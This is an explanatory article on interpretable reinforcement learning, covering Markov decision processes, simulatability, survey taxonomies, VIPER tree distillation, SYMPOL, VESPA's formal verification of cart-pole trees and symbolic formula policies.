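# Interpretable reinforcement learning and the difficulty of long tasks

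## What interpretable reinforcement learning is

Interpretable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers build agents whose decision-making a person can read. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The strongest such agents have mostly been neural networks, which store what they have learned as thousands or millions of numbers. Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning want agents that perform about as well but take the form of a decision tree, a formula, a list of rules or a computer program. They have done this fairly well for short, simple tasks. Long tasks were much harder, at least until 2026, when coding agents (large language models that write, run and revise code over many steps) began to produce programs that play very long games.

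### States, actions and rewards

The usual beginner's task is cart-pole. A cart stands on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. At each time step the agent observes the *state*, which is four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is tipping. It then picks one of two *actions*, push left or push right. The simulator works out the next state and gives a *reward* of one point for each step the pole stays up. The *episode* ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track or time runs out.

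An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes and remembers. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning" is a policy for cart-pole, though a poor one, because it ignores how fast the pole is moving.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

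M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, R the reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent starts out knowing neither T nor R. By acting, it has to find the policy that makes the expected *return*, the total of its discounted rewards, as large as possible:

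E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of a point, and one that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.00004.

Many training methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a classic method, moves its estimate after every step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. In many games the agent observes only part of the state, such as a few rooms of a building, so a good policy usually needs memory.

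### Why anyone wants to look inside

Cart-pole's four numbers vary continuously, so its policy cannot be a table with one row per state. The usual substitute is a *neural policy*, a network that passes the four numbers through layers of weighted sums and outputs a score for each action. A modest network for this task, with two hidden layers of 64 units, contains 4,610 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Anyone can print them out, but a single parameter rarely stands for anything. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that tracing each parameter and scaling that account up to the whole network is intractable, so even experts cannot tell which features of the state the network relies on.

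Safety is one reason to want more than this. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for a simulated moon lander. An engineer uses a solver, a program that searches for cases meeting stated conditions, to look for any state in which the craft is close to the ground and the policy pushes it downwards. If the solver finds one, the lander may crash. If it proves that none exists, it rules out this fault in every state, which no number of test flights could do. Engineers can run the same check on a neural network, but in the paper's experiments the solver's time rose exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to compute.

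A subtler worry is that the agent may have learned the wrong goal. Suppose that in a platform game the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that has learned to fetch the coin and one that has learned to run right get the same return on those levels, so their scores can't be used to distinguish them. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives such misaligned goals, which can be hard to identify, as a reason for wanting policies that people can read.

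Interpretable policies are also easier to repair. If a policy contains a line that amounts to "run right", a person can replace that line. Fixing a neural network requires changing the rewards or the training levels and training again, with no guarantee that the change will work. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) also give legal reasons for interpretability. They argue that fully autonomous cars should be allowed on the streets only after someone has proven them safe with high confidence, and that someone has to establish who was responsible after an accident.

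### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Interpretable reinforcement learning gives people something to read in one of two ways. A policy can be *interpretable by design*, which means that the tree or program people read is the same one that chooses the agent's actions. Policies written as trees, formulas, rule sets, or programs are called *symbolic policies*. Alternatively, the agent keeps its neural network, and someone produces a *post-hoc explanation* of it after training. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) associates the first approach, which it calls transparency, with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?"

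For agents that play video games, the post-hoc explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that mattered for a decision. One way to make one is to blur a patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's output changes. The map shows which parts of the screen matter but not why. For example, a bright spot over the ball could mean the agent is chasing the ball or avoiding it.

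Other methods generate a sentence explaining the agent's action, using examples of people giving reasons for actions. Milani and colleagues warn against these rationalisations because a sentence can be plausible but have no connection with how the agent reached its decision. People then trust the agent more without good reason. Glanois and colleagues make the same complaint about post-hoc methods in general, and note that the problem does not arise when the interpretable policy itself makes the decisions.

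This is probably the best argument for interpretability by design, but it guarantees only that the text is faithful, not that anybody can follow it.

Distillation can fall under either approach. To distil a policy is to train a simpler one, such as a decision tree, to imitate a stronger one called the *teacher*, which is usually a neural network. According to Glanois and colleagues, whether the resulting tree counts as a post-hoc explanation depends on how people use it. If the tree replaces the network, there is no longer a network to explain, and the tree's performance matters more than how closely it copies its teacher. If the network stays in control and the tree is used to explain it, copying the teacher closely matters more, because every mismatch between the two is an error in the explanation.

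### Working out the action by hand

The field's main test of whether people can follow a policy is *simulatability*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Lipton grouped simulatability with two related properties, *decomposability* and *algorithmic transparency*. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A training method is algorithmically transparent if people understand how it behaves, for instance whether it settles on an answer.

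Kohler and colleagues print a policy small enough to try. The task is mountain car, in which an underpowered car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb out. The state is the car's position x and velocity v, and the policy computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. When the car is near the bottom of the valley (x = −0.5) and rolling gently to the right (v = 0.01), the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. When it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. A reader can work out the action by hand in a couple of minutes and, in this case, can also see the strategy behind it. The car pushes in the direction it is already rolling to build momentum.

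A policy's form does not guarantee that it is interpretable. Glanois and colleagues note that a very deep decision tree may not be interpretable, while a network with a few hidden nodes may be. The same applies to programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on learning program policies for scheduling, limits its programs to a depth of four and remarks that people find large programs hard to understand.

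Kohler and colleagues follow Lipton in splitting simulatability into the difficulty of working out one action and the difficulty of reading the whole policy. The two can differ for trees, because working out an action only requires following one branch from root to leaf, however large the rest of the tree is. To measure both without human participants, they rewrote policies as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then recorded the time a processor needed to compute one action and the program's size in bytes. The policies came from a pool of roughly 40,000 that they had distilled from neural teachers: linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree, and small networks.

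Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by computing time, but some networks were more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No kind of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between return and readability was a small network for the moon lander and a tree for the Atari game Pong. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, another Atari game, whose state has 180 dimensions compared with Pong's 20.

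A processor's running time is a crude measure of a person's effort. A more direct test is to show people a game state and the policy and ask them which action follows, as *ReShap* (2026) did with Atari games.

### How the surveys divide the field

Four surveys have tried to put all this work in order, and their authors cut it up in four different ways.

Glanois and colleagues sort methods by which part of the system people can read: the inputs, the models (of how the world responds and of what the agent should prefer) or the decision-making, which covers the policy itself. Readable inputs matter because people can't understand a rule about, say, the 37th output of an image network. An *object-centric state* avoids this problem by listing the objects in a scene with their positions and other properties, instead of giving pixels. Within decision-making, Glanois and colleagues separate a direct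 approach, which searches for a readable policy from the start, from an indirect one, which trains a network and then distils it into a readable policy. The direct approach has to find a policy that is readable and also solves the task. Most of the directly learned, fully interpretable policies they found dealt only with small toy problems.

Milani and colleagues reviewed 49 papers and sorted them by what the explanations are about: the features behind a single action, the training experiences and parts of the task that shaped the agent's behaviour, or the agent's behaviour over the long run. Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a program belongs to the first category but also explains long-term goals. They instead use categories based on the components of reinforcement learning, namely the agent's model, the reward, the state and the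 task. The task category includes hierarchical agents, which split a job into subtasks and assign each to a *skill*, a sub-policy that runs for many steps towards one subgoal.

The largest of the four, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers. It classifies methods by what they explain and how: 176 works explain a whole policy, 90 explain single actions, and only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Program policies are scarce, with three works that learn a program directly and five that fit one to an existing policy. The survey includes papers only up to 2024, so it doesn't cover programs that coding agents have written since.

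These schemes can classify the same work very differently. Dot-to-Dot, a 2019 method for robot manipulation, has a high-level agent that sets subgoals and a low-level agent that reaches them. Milani and colleagues file it under decomposing the reward, Qing and colleagues under explaining the task, and Saulières under interpretable policies. The schemes also disagree about distilled trees. Glanois and colleagues treat them as interpretable policies that researchers obtain indirectly, whereas Milani and colleagues describe the distillation as post-hoc. Claims about how much "interpretable" work exists therefore call for caution.

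The disagreement over whether readability reduces performance is more substantial. Glanois and colleagues find it hard to challenge the common opinion that it does, given what deep learning has achieved, though they mention simple linear policies that performed well against neural ones. They also expect interpretable policies to take more computation to learn, because learning one resembles program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Qing and colleagues are more hopeful and think the trade-off is less rigid than people first assumed. Measurements by Kohler and colleagues partly support both views. On the moon lander, making policies more readable did not reduce return up to a point, but in Seaquest no readable policy was good enough.

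The surveys agree more on what remains unsolved. All four call for better ways to judge whether one method is more interpretable, or one explanation better, than another. Glanois and colleagues also want full interpretability, with readable inputs, models and decisions together, which they considered out of reach for tasks such as driving. Milani and colleagues ask for shared benchmarks and for explanations that draw on rewards and long-run behaviour, whereas most methods so far borrow from work on classifiers. Qing and colleagues list gaps that include making good use of scarce human knowledge and explaining several parts of an agent at once. Saulières asks for more comparisons between methods, better user interfaces and more studies with people. Of the 238 works in that survey, 55 (23 per cent) included a user study, compared with 12 of 49 (24 per cent) in the smaller 2022 sample of Milani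 and colleagues, so user studies do not seem to have become much more common.

Kohler and colleagues raised more basic questions in their announcement of InterpPol, the first workshop on interpretable policies, scheduled for August 2024 in Amherst, Massachusetts. They asked why one should learn interpretable policies at all, and whether trees have practical advantages over networks in keeping an agent to its intended goal. They also asked what an interpretable policy is, how to compare a tree with a program, and when to learn such a policy directly rather than distil it. Other questions were which sequential problems interpretable policies can solve, and whether every task with an interpretable description has an interpretable solution. They considered the lack of definitions and a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge.

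### Long tasks, and nine cases

None of the four surveys lists task length as an open problem. A task's length is its *horizon*, the number of actions in an episode. In the older standard version of cart-pole, an episode stops after 200 steps. The longest tasks for Karel, a simulated robot that short programs steer around a grid, take more than 3,000 steps. Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through dungeons, allows up to 100,000.

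A *long-horizon task* requires thousands of dependent actions, or gives rewards long after the decisions that earned them. Cart-pole lacks this dependence even when run for a million steps, so it is not long-horizon in this sense. Each step earns its reward immediately, and the current state contains everything the agent needs to balance the pole.

Simulatability is also harder to apply to long tasks. A person who needs five seconds to work out each action would take 17 minutes to get through a 200-step cart-pole episode, a little over four hours for an episode of 3,000 steps, and nearly six days of continuous work for a full game of Craftax. Kohler and colleagues note that an operator may have to read a policy many times before an episode ends. Their comparisons did not change when they added up computing time over whole episodes, but that total still measures the work of individual steps.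 Somebody who wants to know where a policy will be in 5,000 steps needs an explanation of longer stretches of behaviour, and the 13 works on sequences that Saulières found provide little basis for one.

Nine cases represent the main families of methods. All but the Sokoban case concern policies that are themselves the readable object.

- **VIPER** represents decision trees that researchers distil from a neural teacher.
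- **Short formulas and rule lists** represent very compact controllers, small enough to print in a few lines.
- **The simulated race car** represents programs in a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language made for one kind of task, with a neural teacher to guide the search.
- **Karel** represents learned program policies, and the attempts to stretch them from short tasks to thousands of steps.
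- **The Atari games** represent rules over objects and rules that choose between skills.
- **Sokoban**, a box-pushing puzzle, represents post-hoc study of a neural policy: researchers open up a trained network and look for a plan inside it.
- **NetHack**, a long and intricate dungeon game, represents programs that people write by hand, in competition with learned policies.
- **Coding agents** represent program policies that a language model writes and revises.
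- **Craftax** represents a program policy at the longest horizon of the nine, 100,000 steps.

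## Decision trees copied from neural networks: VIPER

A decision tree policy is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one number from the state with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to reach the bottom-right square of a two-by-two grid. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) is enough. The agent moves right if it is in the left-hand column and down otherwise.

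Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because most methods adjust a policy's parameters slightly in whichever direction raises the return. A slight change to a tree's threshold usually changes no action, so there is no direction to follow. VIPER avoids this problem by distillation, training the tree to copy a neural network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, and its name stands for "verifiability via iterative policy extraction". They chose trees mainly because computers can prove things about them. Readability was a secondary goal, which is relevant when judging the size of their trees.

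### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. The trouble starts when the tree makes a mistake. It then reaches states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to go on, and makes more mistakes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, deals with this by collecting examples in the states that the imitator itself reaches. VIPER does the same and adds a resampling step. Each round goes as follows:

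1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. For each of these states, record the action that the network, as teacher, would have taken.
3. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from the data, picking states more often the more a mistake there could cost.
5. Fit a fresh tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time.

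After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best tree it has fitted. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

The resampling in step 4 uses information that DAgger ignores. The Q-values of a teacher trained by Q-learning show how much worse the other actions are, as well as which one is right. VIPER gives each state the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s, and the second term is the return after the worst action available there. The weight is the most that a single mistake in that state can cost, provided the teacher takes over afterwards.

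Suppose a cart-pole teacher encounters only two states. In the first, the pole is nearly upright, and the Q-values are 100 for pushing left and 99 for pushing right. In the second, the pole is about to fall to the right, and the Q-values are 10 for left and 90 for right. The weights are 100 − 99 = 1 and 90 − 10 = 80. The data contain the upright state 90 times and the falling state 10 times, and the tree is too small to choose different actions in the two states. If it is fitted to the raw data, it pushes left, which agrees with the teacher 90 per cent of the time but loses 10 × 80 = 800 points. After resampling by weight, the falling state makes up 800/890 of the sample, or about 90 per cent, so the tree pushes right. It then disagrees with the teacher 90 per cent of the time but loses only 90 × 1 = 90 points.

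Bastani and colleagues built a more extreme case to show that agreement with the teacher can be a poor measure of a policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The larger prize is in a side room near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A policy that always walks left matches the teacher at every step except the one where it should enter the side room, so it earns nothing. Always walking right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet earns nearly as much as the teacher does.

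Some teachers have no Q-values because their training method adjusts the policy directly. VIPER replaces the missing Q-values with the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. A state where the network gives one action most of the probability then counts for more than one where the probabilities are nearly equal.

### How mistakes add up over an episode

Imitation gets harder as episodes get longer, and Bastani and colleagues worked out how much harder. They start from an exact relation. Over an episode of T steps,

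teacher's return − imitator's return = the expected sum, over all T steps, of V(s) − Q(s, a)

where the states s are those the imitator reaches and a is the action it takes in each. In other words, the whole shortfall is made up of what the imitator gives away at each step, valued by the teacher's own estimates.

DAgger's guarantee, as Bastani and colleagues restate it, says that the shortfall is at most about

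u × T × ε

Here ε is roughly the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the teacher, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If every mistake lost only a little reward, u would be a small constant and the bound would grow in proportion to T. In many tasks, though, one mistake can lose all later reward, as when the pole falls in cart-pole. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound grows as T².

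That makes a great difference in long tasks. Take a task that pays one point per step, and an imitator that errs once in 10,000 steps. With u = T, the bound allows a loss of 4 points in an episode of 200 steps, which is 2 per cent of the total. At 2,000 steps it allows 400 points, or 20 per cent. At 10,000 steps it allows all 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. (These are worst cases, and a real imitator may recover from most of its mistakes.)

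To improve on this, Bastani and colleagues analysed a variant called Q-DAgger, which trains on mistakes weighted by their cost. Its bound is

T × ε′

where ε′ is the average weighted mistake. This is linear in T, but the cost of a disaster hasn't vanished from the problem. It has moved inside ε′, which stays small only if the imitator is accurate in the critical states where a wrong action is ruinous. If it is, the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas DAgger's bound is quadratic however well the imitator does in those states.

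The number of training rounds the theorem requires grows with T² and with the square of the largest weight, which may itself grow with T. In the worst case, doubling the horizon multiplies the required rounds by sixteen. More fundamentally, the guarantee doesn't cover decision trees. The proof requires a learning method whose overall error stays provably close to the best possible as data accumulate, and no such method is available for trees because their training loss is not convex (it can have many separate low points, so a search may settle in a poor one). VIPER instead refits the tree with CART every round. Bastani and colleagues call this a heuristic, and the evidence that it works is experimental.

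### From 3 nodes to 9,757

The heuristic worked very well on short tasks. The table lists the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted and the number of tests in each, which is just under half the number of nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Tests | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | 21 | 21 |
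| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree got the highest possible return in the first three tasks. Half-cheetah, a task with a simulated two-legged runner, has no maximum return, and the tree reached 96 per cent of the network's.

The resampling made the trees much smaller. To win Atari Pong by the full 21 points, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. To win by 20 points on average, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is that VIPER prioritizes accuracy in critical states. Raising VIPER's margin from 20 points to 21 took a tree six times as large.

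Choosing an action with the Pong tree takes at most 16 tests, because Bastani and colleagues capped the depth at 16. Reading every test at ten seconds each would take about an hour for the Pong tree and more than 13 hours for the half-cheetah tree, which has 4,878 tests. The reader would still have to understand how the tests fit together. The cart-pole tree is interpretable by any standard, and the toy Pong tree probably is. It's hard to say the same of the half-cheetah tree, even though each of its tests is a simple comparison.

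The Pong tree also gets an easier input than the screen image its teacher works from. Its input is an object-centric state with the ball's position and velocity and several measurements of the paddle's motion. Later researchers have distilled other Atari policies into tree-shaped programs that take similar lists of objects as input.

Half-cheetah's tree probably grew so large partly because the actions are continuous. If each leaf holds a fixed number, the tree can only approximate a smooth response in steps, with one leaf for each step. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) distils policies for such tasks into trees whose leaves hold linear formulas and whose tests use weighted sums of several features. These trees should need fewer leaves, but each test is harder to read.

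### Finding a losing state in Pong

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees so that they could prove things about how a policy behaves, and toy Pong is an example. The game has no opponent, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep a ball in play as it bounces off the walls and ceiling. The 31-node tree survived the full 250 steps in tests, but they wanted to prove that it would never lose, however long the game went on.

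No solver can check infinitely many steps one at a time, so they proved a claim about a single bounce. Suppose the ball starts in the upper half of the screen. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and come back. If the ball returns from every possible starting position and velocity, the same argument applies to every later bounce, so the proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

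The tree's form makes the claim easy to check. Each leaf applies one action to a region with straight edges, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the claim can be written as a set of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave these to the solver Z3, which searched for a starting state from which the ball gets past the paddle.

The solver found a losing state. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined this case, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked, though that changes the game rather than the policy. They ran the solver again after each repair, and it proved that no losing state remained. Every check took less than five seconds.

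The original network did not lose from that starting state, so the tree's fault did not come from the network. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network would lose from other starting states.

A comparison on Atari Pong suggests how much easier trees are to check. Bastani and colleagues didn't have the equations of the real game, so they measured robustness instead, meaning how far the inputs can shift before the policy changes its action. Measuring the tree's robustness took under three seconds per state. For a network trained on the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

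The cart-pole result was weaker. Bastani and colleagues had no equivalent of the single bounce, so they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten of an episode's 200 steps, using a simplified version of the physics.

### Training the tree directly

Even a perfect copying method optimises the wrong thing. Kohler and colleagues point out that the best small tree for a task may differ substantially from the small tree that best imitates a network. The network's strategy may need thousands of tests to reproduce, when a slightly different strategy would need only a few. The natural remedy is to train the tree directly on the reward.

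Early attempts did badly. Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q-iteration, which retrains a tree as the estimates of return improve, but after 200,000 episodes of cart-pole it had reached a return of only 104 out of 200. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, got much further by making the tree smooth. In their *differentiable decision tree*, each test computes a weighted sum of all the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve to decide how much of the state goes to each side, such as 70 per cent to the left and 30 per cent to the right. The tree's output mixes the leaves in those proportions. A small change in any parameter therefore changes the output a little, so ordinary gradient training works.

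Such a tree is hard to read, because every test involves every feature and every state reaches every leaf. Silva and colleagues, who also tested their trees on human readers, therefore convert it after training. At each test they keep only the feature with the largest weight and restore a sharp threshold, and at each leaf they keep only the preferred action. The conversion lowered the average return only from 500 to 499.5 in cart-pole, but from 97.9 to −88 in the moon lander task.

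Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, call this gap *information loss* and argue that VIPER has it too, since in both cases training optimises one policy and people end up with another. Their own method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary decision tree with hard tests throughout, so nobody has to convert it at the end. Each test holds a score and a threshold for every feature and uses the feature with the highest score. The tests give yes-or-no answers when the agent acts, but the algorithm treats them as smooth when it computes its update, a technique known as a straight-through operator.

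The drawback is that training is unstable, because a change to the test at the top of the tree can send most states down different paths and so change the agent's behaviour all at once. Marton and colleagues steady the training by collecting more experience between updates as the agent improves, and by averaging each update over more data. They also keep a neural network as the *critic*, which estimates returns during training. The critic doesn't choose actions, so people who only want to read the finished policy can ignore it.

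SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, and Marton and colleagues report returns comparable to those of neural networks in most of their tasks. They consider VIPER's trees, which have around 1,000 nodes, suitable for verification but not for reading.

The objection that information is lost is fair for small trees but weaker for VIPER in general. Bastani and colleagues' trees lost no performance in three of four tasks and 4 per cent in the other, but they were less compact. Some of the excess size may come from CART rather than from imitation. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, observes that CART picks the best test at each node without considering the tests below it, which often leads to a poor overall structure. Gradient training adjusts all the tests together.

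SYMPOL, however, needs someone to fix the tree's maximum depth in advance. In principle, an agent could learn the shape of its tree too. In a scheme from 2021, the agent can make a test, such as "is x ≤ 1?", for a small penalty before it acts, and its sequence of tests and actions traces out a tree. For the result to be a tree, however, the agent must choose using only the test results, not the state itself. Kohler and colleagues show that this turns an ordinary task into one where the agent observes only part of the state and has no memory, which is notoriously hard. On very simple tasks for which they already knew the best tree, reinforcement learning consistently failed to find it, but it consistently succeeded on comparable tasks where nothing was hidden from the agent. For small problems, solvers can also search for the best tree by integer programming, as Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and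 colleagues (2025) do in *SPOT*.

Other researchers have replaced the single tree with a *rule ensemble*, a collection of if-then rules that each contribute to an action's score. One rule for cart-pole might be "if the pole leans right by more than 0.02 and is tipping further right, add 1.5 to the score for pushing right". The agent adds up the contributions from the rules that apply and takes the action with the highest total. *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such sums to estimate Q-values. Its algorithm keeps the number of rules fixed. It repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight, adds the most useful new one it can find and recalculates all the weights, until the error stops falling.

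A follow-up, *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the rules as the actor, the part that chooses actions, and a neural network as the critic. SYMPOL divides the work the same way. The method matched or beat representative alternatives, including symbolic ones, in seven environments.

Whether rules are easier to read than a tree depends on how many rules there are. *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* argues that a person can interpret one rule at a time and work out its contribution mentally. It also notes that every leaf of a tree can become a rule, so an ensemble can express anything a tree can. But several rules may apply to the same state, and the reader then has to add up their contributions, whereas only one leaf of a tree applies to any state.

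### Proofs that cover more of the episode

Bastani and colleagues' proof for cart-pole covered ten steps. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *VESPA*, and their results cast doubt on test scores as evidence of safety. They used VIPER to distil 21 cart-pole trees, with up to 128 leaves each, and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart on the track for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any of the trees, and for 20 of them they found starting states that led to failure within 200 steps.

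Some of these failures were extremely rare. One tree with a nearly perfect return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of catching such a failure. A ten-step proof would not have helped either, because the trees with the highest returns all passed for the first ten steps.

VESPA's verifier works with whole regions of states. It begins with a four-dimensional box that contains every possible starting state of cart-pole. The tree's thresholds cut this box into pieces, so that all the states in a piece lead to the same action. The verifier then calculates where the physics can take each piece in one step, rounding outwards so that it misses no reachable state, and checks whether any part has left the safe region. It repeats this for each step. If it reaches the last step without finding a violation, it has proved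 that the tree keeps the system in the safe region for that many steps from every starting state. A violation may be a false alarm, because the rounding makes the boxes slightly too large.

König and colleagues' new idea is to use a failed proof to guide further training. They trace back ten steps from the box where the proof failed, to the states that led there. Ordinary training might never reach these states, so half of the next round of training episodes start from them. After training, they verify the tree again.

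On cart-pole, starting from SYMPOL trees, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without the problem states reached 85.2, so much of the improvement came from training further and keeping only the trees that verified at least as well. The problem states mainly saved time, as two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten without. However, the trees' average return on the original task fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suspect this is because the extra training episodes stopped at step 200.

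The results were better on a version of mountain car with continuous actions, where the car had to reach the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original trees met this requirement. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that provably did, compared with 46 for the loop without problem states. The average return also rose slightly.

The verifier did not complete a proof of all 200 steps for any cart-pole tree. In 40 of the 48 runs it ran out of memory, because the tree keeps cutting the boxes into more pieces as the steps continue. Larger trees and states with more dimensions make this worse. The toy Pong proof avoided this difficulty because the problem started afresh each time the ball returned. Bastani and colleagues suggested looking for a similar set of states in cart-pole that the system never leaves once inside.

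## Short formulas and rule lists as controllers

Engineers have long controlled machines with formulas, which can compute the smooth responses that decision trees only approximate. The usual industrial controller, PID, adds up three terms: the present error (the gap between a measurement and its target), the accumulated past error, and how fast the error is changing. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97 per cent of the regulatory ones had this structure.

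With PID, the form of the formula is fixed and an engineer tunes its constants. Reinforcement learning researchers search for the form as well. Their methods are related to *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, but they look for a formula that earns a high return instead.

### Training a network to propose formulas

*Deep symbolic policy* is a method from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021). It treats a formula as a sequence of tokens, each of which is an operator, a variable or a constant. If every operator comes before the things it combines, the seven tokens

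+, ×, 7, angle, ×, 2, tipping speed

spell out 7 × angle + 2 × tipping speed. A recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, gives a probability to each possible next token. The search then goes as follows:

1. The network proposes a batch of formulas, token by token.
2. Each formula controls the system, and its return becomes its score.
3. The algorithm discards all but the best-scoring formulas and adjusts the network to make those more likely.
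4. After many batches, the best formula found becomes the policy.

Like SYMPOL's critic, the network is needed only for training, and readers of the finished formula can ignore it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but in step 3 Landajuela and colleagues train on the top of the batch, because the goal is to find one good formula. They call this approach risk-seeking. Suppose one network proposes cart-pole formulas that all return 150, while another proposes formulas that return 10 nineteen times out of 20 and 200 the other time. The second network averages only 19.5, but it finds a perfect controller. To keep the search varied, the researchers also discourage the network from putting too much probability on a few choices and adjust its starting probabilities.

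Many machines need several actions at once, such as a torque for each joint of a robot. If there are a million candidate formulas for each of three joints, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. Landajuela and colleagues avoid searching them all by *anchoring*. They first train an ordinary neural policy for all three joints. Then they search for a formula for the first joint while the neural policy controls the other two. They fix that formula, search for one for the second joint, and then replace the network on the third. This takes three searches of a million candidates each. However, anchoring requires a good neural policy to start with, and it selects the early formulas to work alongside that network.

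Landajuela and colleagues report that their formulas beat seven leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average rank and average normalised return across eight benchmark tasks. A neural policy may still have done better on particular tasks, but the result is evidence against the idea that readable policies always perform worse.

The proposer can also be a language model. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model writes small control programs and a separate optimiser tunes their constants.

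### Breeding formulas

*Genetic programming* uses a population of formulas instead of a proposing network. Hein, Udluft and Runkler designed their version (*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, 2017) for industrial systems such as gas turbines, where letting an untrained agent experiment would be dangerous. They train neural networks on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action, then test the formulas in this learned *world model*.

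The first generation of formulas is random. To make the next generation, the algorithm picks formulas that scored well and swaps a part of one with a part of another. It also makes small changes to constants, simplifies some formulas and adds new random ones. A formula's complexity score counts one point for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, two for each division and five for each "if". The algorithm returns the best formula at every level of complexity, so an engineer can weigh performance against simplicity.

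For mountain car, the cheapest successful policy costs a single point:

action = velocity

This is the momentum strategy of Kohler and colleagues' three-score policy, reduced to one term. More complex formulas reach the hilltop sooner. Those with a complexity of five or more had a median penalty of 41.8 in the world model, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy whose complexity on the same scale would be 1,581.

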